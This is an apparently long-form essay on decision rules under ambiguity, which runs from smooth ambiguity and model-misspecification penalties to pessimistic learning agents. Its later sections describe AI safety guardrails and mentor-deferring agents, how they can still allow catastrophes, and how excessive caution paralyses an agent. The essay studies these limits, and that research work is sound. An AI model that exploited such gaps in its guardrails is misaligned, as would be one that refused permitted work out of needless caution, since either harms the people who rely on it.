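*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule that uses the agent's beliefs about which model is right. Its example is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different answers, and has some idea of how credible each expert is.

Suppose the machine's owner has heard 1% from one expert and 30% from another. She gives the first a probability of 0.862 of being right and the second 0.138, which makes her average estimate 5%. She works out the expected value of running the machine under each model, as before. She then transforms each value x with a curve that makes bad values count for more, such as

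φ(x) = −e^(−θx)

and averages the results using her weights. The number θ measures how much she dislikes not knowing which model is right. Leaving the machine off always scores −1.

If θ is 0.01, running it scores

−(0.862 × e^(−0.089) + 0.138 × e^(0.23)) = −0.96

which is better than −1, so she runs it. If θ is 0.1, running it scores −1.73, so she leaves it off. Her choice switches at a θ of about 0.052. Her beliefs are the same throughout, and only her attitude to the uncertainty changes. As θ grows without limit, the rule turns into maxmin.

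Klibanoff and colleagues see this separation as an advantage over maxmin, in which a wider set of models may reflect poorer information, more caution or both. The rule is also less sensitive than maxmin to implausible models. Suppose the owner gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to a new model in which disaster is certain. With θ at 0.01, the score for running the machine falls only from −0.962 to −0.964. Under maxmin, the value of running it falls from −23 to −100, however little she believes the new model.

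The drawback is that she needs a weight for each model. If she can't say how probable a disaster is, she may not be able to say how probable it is that the first expert is right.

### When every model on the list may be wrong

All these rules assume that the true risk is somewhere in the owner's range. Hansen and Sargent, the economists who distinguished doubts about a prior from doubts about a model, developed a rule for someone who has one reference model and suspects that it is only approximately right. She considers every alternative model, but adds a penalty that grows with its distance from the reference model. The value of an act is the lowest total she can find:

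minimum over p of [expected utility under p + λ × D(p, q)]

Here q is the reference model, p is an alternative, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. A small λ means she fears large errors in her model.

Suppose her reference model puts the risk at 5%, and λ is 100.

| Risk in the alternative model | Expected value of running | Penalty | Total |
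|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the reference model) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | −1 | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| 13.7% | −5.07 | 5.52 | 0.45 |
| 30% | −23 | 32.4 | 9.4 |

The lowest total is 0.45, at a risk of 13.7%, so she still runs the machine. The expected result is worse under the 30% model, but that model is so far from her reference model that the penalty outweighs the loss. If λ is 50, the penalties halve, and the least favourable model has a risk of about 32% and a total of −6.9, so she leaves the machine off. She switches from running it to leaving it off when λ falls below about 93.

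She doesn't have to search through the alternatives, because the lowest total equals

−λ × ln E[e^(−u/λ)]

where u is the utility of the outcome and the average uses only the reference model. The formula also shows that, with a single reference model, she makes the same choices as someone who trusts the model completely but is more averse to risk. Her choices about the machine therefore can't reveal whether she doubts her model or just hates large losses.

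People often have several models and doubt all of them. An article from Bocconi University gives the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The government has climate scenarios from different groups of scientists, but all of them may miss what matters most. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty rule to this case. It calls the models that scientists have proposed "structured", and all other probability distributions, which have no scientific backing, "unstructured". The unstructured models form a "protective belt" around the structured ones, and each one's penalty depends on its distance from the nearest structured model.

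Suppose new research narrows the owner's range to between 1% and 8%. Running the machine is now worth at least 1.2 under every model in the range, so she would run it under any of the earlier rules that use the whole range. But if she fears that the whole range is wrong, and λ is 100, running it is worth −4.9, so she leaves it off. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that their rule approaches maxmin as λ grows without bound. Someone who follows maxmin relies completely on her list of models, even though the rule may look like the most cautious one possible.

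Their rule also requires the agent to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain act unless the act is better under every structured model, after allowing for errors in each. Formenti explains that dropping this requirement separates the fear that each model is wrong from the dislike of not knowing which is best. Suppose the owner keeps λ at 100 for each of her two experts' models and takes an ordinary weighted average of the results. She gets 0.862 × 8.0 + 0.138 × (−37.1), or about 1.8, and runs the machine. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the same family of rules to statistical estimates and adds a version that allows more flexible attitudes to misspecification.

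These penalty rules have a serious weakness when the process is new. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is infinite for any alternative that assigns positive probability to something the reference model rules out. If the owner's only model assigns disaster zero probability, the value of running the machine is exactly 10, however small λ is. If the model instead assigns it a probability of one in a million and λ is 5, the value is about −31. The rule can therefore make her extremely cautious about a danger that someone has put in a model, but it gives no protection against one that nobody has thought of, which is the protection the designers of Castle Bravo needed.

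### Looking for an option that rarely does badly

The owner may have options besides running the machine or leaving it off. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, instead of trying to predict which one will happen. Analysts look for the conditions under which each strategy does badly, then for strategies that do tolerably well across most of the futures.

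Suppose the owner can build a small version of the machine that gains 4 if it is safe and loses 8 if it isn't.

| Option | Value if the risk is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full machine | 8.9 | 4.5 | −23 |
| Run the small version | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small version is better than doing nothing across the whole range, though it isn't the best option at 1% or 5%. It becomes worse than doing nothing only if the risk is above 33%, compared with 9.1% for the full machine. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is below 33%.

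She could also compare the options by regret, which is how far an option's value falls below that of the best option at the same risk. The largest regret is 23.4 for the full machine, at a risk of 30%, 8.9 for leaving both off, at a risk of 1%, and about 5 for the small version. To keep her largest regret as low as possible, she would choose the small version.

Both approaches are sensible when such a compromise exists. The owner of a factory can usually start with one production line. But she may learn nothing about a dangerous process from a small version of it, or the small version may be just as dangerous. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could not have limited the damage by igniting a small part of it. If the only choices are to run the full process or not run it, testing both choices against many futures shows where each does badly, but the owner still has to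 decide how much weight to give those futures.

### Precaution and its costs

Laws and treaties often handle this problem with a precautionary principle, which in its loosest form means only that lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave it a more exact form, which Sunstein discusses in his paper on Knightian uncertainty. Gardiner drew on the political philosopher John Rawls, who had defended maxmin for a narrow range of cases. In Gardiner's version, people should take precautions against the worst outcome if

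- they have no reliable information about the probabilities,
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees,
- the other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept, and
- the threat is realistic.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would choose the second. But if you knew that the chance of getting shot was one in 10 million, you might reasonably prefer the first.

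The advice is hard to dispute under these conditions, but many real cases don't meet them. The machine's owner knows the risk is between 1% and 30%, a situation Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Whether the second condition holds depends on what the gain of 10 represents, since she may not care much about a slightly cheaper plastic but would care about a cure for a common cancer.

Sunstein's main objection to simply eliminating the worst case is that this may impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or even "miracles", and create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown. In an article for the Cato Institute, he argues that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, the limit then in force on arsenic in American drinking water might, in the worst case, have led to more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seems to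 require a stricter one. But if a stricter limit could also do harm, for instance by making water more expensive for poor households, the principle forbids the stricter limit too.

This objection defeats a rule that forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe. It is less damaging to maxmin, which compares the worst cases of all the options and so always gives an answer. But maxmin may not favour the option that cautious people expect. Suppose leaving the machine off has its own danger, because the machine might have prevented an epidemic. If that danger has a probability of between 0% and 40% and would also mean a loss of 100, the worst case for leaving the machine off is −40. The worst case for running it is −23, so maxmin now favours running it, even if running it does nothing about the other risks. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule to argue against a new technology has to examine the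 worst case without it just as carefully.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein argues that the maximin rule is generally a bad guide to regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may already favour eliminating them.

Regulators can sometimes use break-even analysis to decide without a single trusted probability. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having whatever the probabilities are. The machine's owner could decide the same way if her range of probabilities were entirely below or entirely above her break-even point of 9.1%, but her range includes it, so this method can't settle her choice.

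She could also wait for more information. If she could learn from a study which of her two experts was right, she could run the machine only if the risk was 1%. That plan has an expected value of 0.862 × 8.9, or about 7.7, compared with 4.5 for running it now. The study is therefore worth up to about 3.2 to her, even if she cares only about expected value. Sunstein points out that waiting has downsides too, and that people who lack the information to make a decision often can't calculate the value of waiting either.

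### The Bayesian case against maxmin

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maxmin does not even make people cautious. He imagines two boxes, each with two drawers. You choose a drawer without knowing which box you have.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average $5) |
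| Drawer B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 |

Most people would choose drawer B. But if you treat only the choice of box as ambiguous, the worst average payoff is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. Under maxmin, you therefore choose A, and you lose $1,000 in 99% of cases. Soares concludes that the rule divides uncertainty into two kinds for no good reason, making you too defensive about one and as reckless about the other as ordinary Bayesians seem to him.

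He thinks caution belongs in the utilities instead. He would rather have a sure $100 than a gamble with a 99.9% chance of paying $101 that otherwise costs him $898. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollar would help. If the payoffs were already in units of utility, he would take the gamble.

Defenders of maxmin can use the same remedy, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also has a utility function. If losing $1,000 is painful enough, someone who follows maxmin will also choose drawer B. So the boxes show that maxmin gives no extra protection against known risks, but its defenders don't need to claim that it does. Changing the utilities can't explain the common choices at Ellsberg's urn, where every bet offers the same prize, so Soares has to call those choices mistaken.

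Another objection is that the result depends on which models a person includes. If the owner's range runs from 1% to 9%, running the machine is worth 0.1 in the worst case, so she runs it. If she adds one eccentric expert's estimate of 10%, the worst case falls to −1 and she leaves it off. Soares gives an extreme example, in which a tennis match has already finished. Someone who hasn't heard the result might say her probability that a given player won should be either 0% or 100%, but she doesn't know which. If she follows maxmin, she will refuse to bet on either player, even at a billion to one in her favour.

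One reply is that she has chosen the wrong set. A sensible set would include only probabilities that her evidence could justify, and her evidence doesn't support 0% or 100% just because the match is over. This is reasonable, but the rule doesn't include a way to decide which probabilities belong in the set, which is the hardest part of the decision. Bayesians have a similar difficulty, since moving a single estimate from 9% to 10% also changes whether the owner runs the machine. But they can give an eccentric expert's estimate a small weight, rather than having to include it fully or leave it out.

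The tennis match also shows how maxmin can lead to inconsistency over time. Suppose the person plans to toss a coin and bet on whichever player it picks. The plan gives her a 50% chance of winning at odds of a billion to one, whoever won the match, so she approves of it. Once the coin has landed, the bet is on a particular player, and under maxmin she refuses it.

For the same reason, she may want to avoid free information. Suppose the machine's owner knows that the risk is exactly 5%, so she plans to run it. A lamp on the side is equally likely to show red or green. She knows that either every unsafe machine shows red or every unsafe machine shows green, but has no idea which. If she looks and sees red, the risk is either 10% (0.05/0.5) or zero. In the worst case, running the machine is worth −1, so she leaves it off. She would do the same if she saw green. Looking at the lamp would therefore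 make her give up an expected value of 4.5 whatever it showed, so she would pay to keep it covered. A Bayesian who gives the two theories about the lamp equal weight would still put the risk at 5% after looking, and free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected value.

The owner could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before she looks at the lamp and sticking to it. The plan "Run it whatever the colour" is worth 4.5 under both theories about the lamp. This works if she can commit herself to the plan, but once the lamp is red, following her own rule means breaking it.

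Another solution, from economics, is to enlarge the set of models to contain every combination of what each signal might mean. The enlarged set includes a model in which the risk is 10% after either red or green, and so 10% overall. With this set, she leaves the machine off from the start and never changes her mind. But she knows the overall risk is 5%, so she is consistent only because she guards against a model she knows is false.

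The difficulty with learning also arises outside contrived examples like the lamps. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) considers an agent who doesn't know how her data relate to what she wants to find out. If she assumes the worst about this relation, she ignores the data as uninformative. The paper proposes that she instead minimise her largest possible regret, which lets her learn something from the data, though it guarantees only incomplete learning.

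Soares makes a related complaint, that people who follow maxmin stay defensive even after nature has proved harmless. This is true if they never revise their set of models, but if they discard models that the evidence has made very improbable, a long safe record will eventually make them less cautious. Neither they nor Bayesians will have such a record before the first run of a process that nobody can test.

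Soares concedes that maxmin may be a useful rule of thumb for people, because they are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. But the owner could also correct for overconfidence directly. Suppose she finds that when people like her have put a risk at 5%, disaster has followed about 10% of the time. She should then use 10%, which gives running the machine an expected value of −1, so under the ordinary expected-value rule she should leave it off.

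## Should an agent avoid whatever it has not seen done safely?

An owner who leaves her machine off for fear of the worst case may never find out whether the fear was justified. This matters more when she faces a long series of choices, because the result of each choice can improve later ones. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how to choose well while gathering data, the recommended attitude toward untried options is optimism in some situations and pessimism in others.

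Suppose an agent must choose between two options 1,000 times. The known option always gives a reward of 1. Nobody has tried the other, which gives the same reward every time, equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. An agent that assumes the worst never tries it and gets 1,000 in total. An agent that assumes the best tries it once. If the reward is 1.2, the agent keeps choosing it and gains 0.2 on every step, or 200 in total. If the reward is 0.8, the agent loses 0.2 once and goes back to the known option. The expected gain from trying it is therefore 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 0.2, or about 100.

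Suppose the trial also has a probability q of ending all payoffs for good. The agent's expected payoff from trying the new option is then (1 − q) × 1,099.9, which is more than 1,000 only if q is below about 9%. Having a million steps ahead instead of a thousand hardly changes this limit, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow with the number of steps.

### Optimism when mistakes can be undone

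Real payoffs usually vary, so one trial isn't enough. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, the agent tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

m + √(2 ln t / n)

Here m is the option's average payoff so far, n is how many times the agent has tried it, and t is the number of steps so far. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a margin of error, which is large for options the agent has rarely tried.

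This rule limits the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than if it had always picked the best option. If each option's true average lies within its margin, the best option's score is at least its true average, and a worse option's score is at most its true average plus two margins. The agent can therefore pick the worse option only while twice the worse option's margin is at least the gap d between the two true averages, which happens at most 8 ln t / d² times in t steps. With a gap of 0.2, the agent picks the worse option at most about 2,760 times in a million steps, for a regret of at most about 550. Always picking the worse option would give a regret of 200,000. The full proof adds a small allowance for true averages that fall outside their margins.

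Optimism works here because an agent that overrates an option soon finds out and can go back. But the rule makes it try everything at least once. If each of a hundred options carries an independent 1% risk of ending all payoffs, trying them all carries a 63% risk of ruin.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has to choose using only records of what others did and the rewards they received. If it overrates a poorly documented option, no new data will correct the error. A common rule is therefore to pick the option with the highest lower bound, m − b, where m is the estimated reward and b is the margin of error.

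Suppose option A succeeded in 700 of 1,000 records and option B in all four of its records. Margins of error that hold for both options at once with 95% probability are about 0.05 for A and 0.74 for B, so the lower bounds on their success rates are 0.65 and 0.26. An agent that picks the option with the highest lower bound picks A. Picking B for its higher average would have exposed the agent to the optimizer's curse.

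If the margins hold, the rule guarantees that the agent loses at most twice the best option's margin compared with choosing that option. This is because the chosen option's true average is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any other option, and that is at least the other option's true average minus twice its margin. If A is the best option, the most the agent can lose is about 0.09. If B is the best, the formula gives 1.48, which is no limit because payoffs run from 0 to 1. The agent is therefore sure to do nearly as well as the best well-documented option, but it may miss a much better one that nobody has tried much.

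### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this kind of pessimism to an agent that keeps learning in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after every action. It starts with a prior over these models and updates it by Bayes' rule.

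A number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses a plan by applying the worst-case rule to only those models.

| World-model | Agent's probability | Value of a familiar plan | Value of a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
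| 3 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

The new plan has an average value of about 0.75, so an agent that maximised expected value would choose it. With β at 80%, the set contains the first two models, the new plan's worst case is 0.8, and the pessimistic agent chooses it too. With β at 95%, the set also includes the third model, the worst case falls to 0.1, and the pessimistic agent keeps to the familiar plan.

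A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the mentor choose if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks the mentor 15% of the time.

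According to the main safety theorem, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, unless the mentor chose the action. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a model we can call the true world's twin. The twin matches the true world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever, so no evidence from before the event can favour one over the other. While the twin is in the agent's set, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action, or asks the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

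If w is the twin's prior probability, the chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. At 99% pessimism, the formula gives a bound of 10,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor makes every choice would help, because the data would make the true world much more probable. But the data would make the twin more probable by the same factor. If the twin is a thousandth as probable as the true world, the agent still needs a β of at least 99.999% to keep the chance below 1%.

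The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. Curing a disease for the first time is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. The agent also doesn't treat doing nothing as especially safe. If it runs a power grid that nobody has ever left unattended, doing nothing would also be unprecedented.

A second theorem shows that this caution need not make the agent useless. In the long run, its expected reward at least matches the mentor's, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. Roughly, any model that keeps a substantial probability must eventually predict the results of the agent's actions correctly, so the worst case in the set approaches the truth. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses between them with a fair coin, but the agent learns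 to choose heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes. They note that no agent can have a limit on its regret in every possible world, because some worlds contain traps. For example, an agent that must choose between two doors may pick the one that locks it in an empty room forever, and nothing it learns afterwards can recover the loss.

Both theorems assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The safety theorem covers only events that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. A list of all computable worlds would make the first assumption almost harmless, but no real computer could work through it. With a shorter list, even the most pessimistic model may predict a far better outcome than the real one, as Castle Bravo's designers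 found.

### Can an agent do without the true model?

A real agent cannot include the true world among its hypotheses, because the world contains the agent and is far more complex than anything the agent can compute. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI safety, developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described it as a framework for non-realizability, learning theory's term for misspecification.

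Their models can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the version set out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each model gives a set of probability distributions for every action instead of a single one. The outcome may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may change in response to what the agent has done. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to its own movements but only sets of probabilities to what people will do.

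Suppose a lamp flashes twice in each round, and an agent can bet on the colour of either flash or both, winning 1 for each right bet and losing 1 for each wrong one. In one of its models, the second flash is always red and the first can be any colour. Under that model, the agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by betting only on the second flash, and choosing red. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guaranteed 1, rather than against the 2 that someone who foresaw both colours could win.

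The agent still has to find out which of its models are true. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret on every model will earn, on average, about as much reward as the best guarantee that any true model offers. Such an agent assumes the worst about whatever a model leaves open, but it can't also assume the worst about which model is true, or it would never discover the better guarantees. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) adapts the UCB approach to this setting. For one broad type of learning problem, Appel and Kosoy's bound implies that average regret shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, although their algorithm needs too much computation to be practical.

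This weakens the assumption that the truth is on the list, but at least one of the agent's partial descriptions must still be true. If the second flash turns green in round 500, the model is false and its guarantee no longer holds.

The regret bound also does not protect against ruin that lasts from one round to the next. If an action can end all later payoffs, a true model must allow for rounds in which every action pays nothing. The guaranteed payoff is then zero, so even an agent that causes the ruin has zero regret.

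The ordinary worst-case rule led the machine's owner to break her plan after looking at a lamp. She knew the risk was exactly 5%, but not whether all unsafe machines showed red or all showed green. Infra-Bayesianism does solve this problem. For each theory, its update keeps the value her plan would have had if the lamp had shown the other colour. If she had planned to run the machine either way and sees red, her options compare as follows.

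| Theory | Value of the green case | Total if she runs it | Total if she leaves it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe machines show red | 5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 |
| Unsafe machines show green | −0.5 | −0.5 + 5 = 4.5 | −0.5 |

The worst total is 4.5 if she runs the machine and −0.5 if she leaves it off, so she sticks to her plan.

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In a test with ambiguity, it had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents. But the test problems were stateless, meaning no action changed what was possible later, so the agent could not make a permanent mistake.

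### Limits on the chance of harm

A less ambitious use of pessimism is to block individual actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under a pessimistic but still plausible theory. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The majority may be wrong, but the most worried member's estimate of the harm is at least as high as the correct one.

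Theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and under them an action has a 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively.

| α | Theories kept | Highest chance of harm |
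|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 1% |
| 0.02 | First three | 20% |
| 0.005 | All four | 90% |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate, which averages over all four theories, is about 2%, so the supposedly cautious estimate in the top row is actually the lower of the two.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest estimate in the set is never below the true chance of harm. For example, if the true theory's prior is 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. No α is small enough if the true theory's prior is zero.

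One experiment tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, in which the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. It ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Explosions were few when α was close to 0, but the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no explosions when the permitted risk was low enough.

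Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 actions at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk unless the limit accounts for how many actions the agent will take.

### Whose prior?

In these theorems, the prior belongs to the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that anyone judging whether an agent might cause a catastrophe should use the designer's or a third party's uncertainty. If the designer gave the agent its prior, that prior is part of what she is assessing, so using it to judge the agent would assume that it works.

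Suppose a designer has a proof that her agent has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the true world is on the agent's list. She is 90% sure that it is, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the case the proof doesn't cover. The agent can't do this calculation, because it gives no probability to worlds that aren't on its list.

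Marklund and colleagues also include the designer's uncertainty about how to write down her own preferences, which she may not have had time to finish working out. They use her prior to calculate two values. The baseline value is what she can expect if nobody switches the agent on, and the orthogonal value is what she could expect if the world followed a simple course unrelated to her preferences. An agent that lowers her value from the baseline to the orthogonal value has caused a full catastrophe, because it has undone everything that made her situation good. In a small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is halfway to a full catastrophe.

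### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of such caution is paralysis. Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem, because some simple theories that predict harm from harmless actions will fit any amount of data. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent avoids paralysis by letting a mentor try new things, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help their guardrail in a similar way.

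This makes the agent depend on the mentor's judgement. The safety theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does, so a mentor could try an untested option that has a 9% chance of ending everything. If the mentor never tries it, the agent may never learn that it yields 1.2. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably take only actions that the mentor might have taken. That is reassuring when the mentor is experienced, but no human mentor has experience with the first run of a new process, such as the first nuclear test in July 1945.

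Caution can also do harm by leaving an existing danger in place. Under Marklund and colleagues' definition, an agent that does nothing can't be catastrophic if the world turns out as it would have without the agent, even if the agent could have stopped an epidemic. This definition is reasonable for deciding whether the agent caused a catastrophe, but someone deciding whether to use the agent also has to consider the harm from the epidemic.

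Suppose the known option still yields 1 per step, but each step now has a 0.1% chance of ending all payoffs. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps to it can expect a total of about 632. A new option has an even chance of removing this danger and otherwise changes nothing, so if trying it were safe, the agent could expect about 816. The agent should therefore try the new option unless the trial has more than about a 23% chance of ending all payoffs. That threshold was 9% when the known option was safe.
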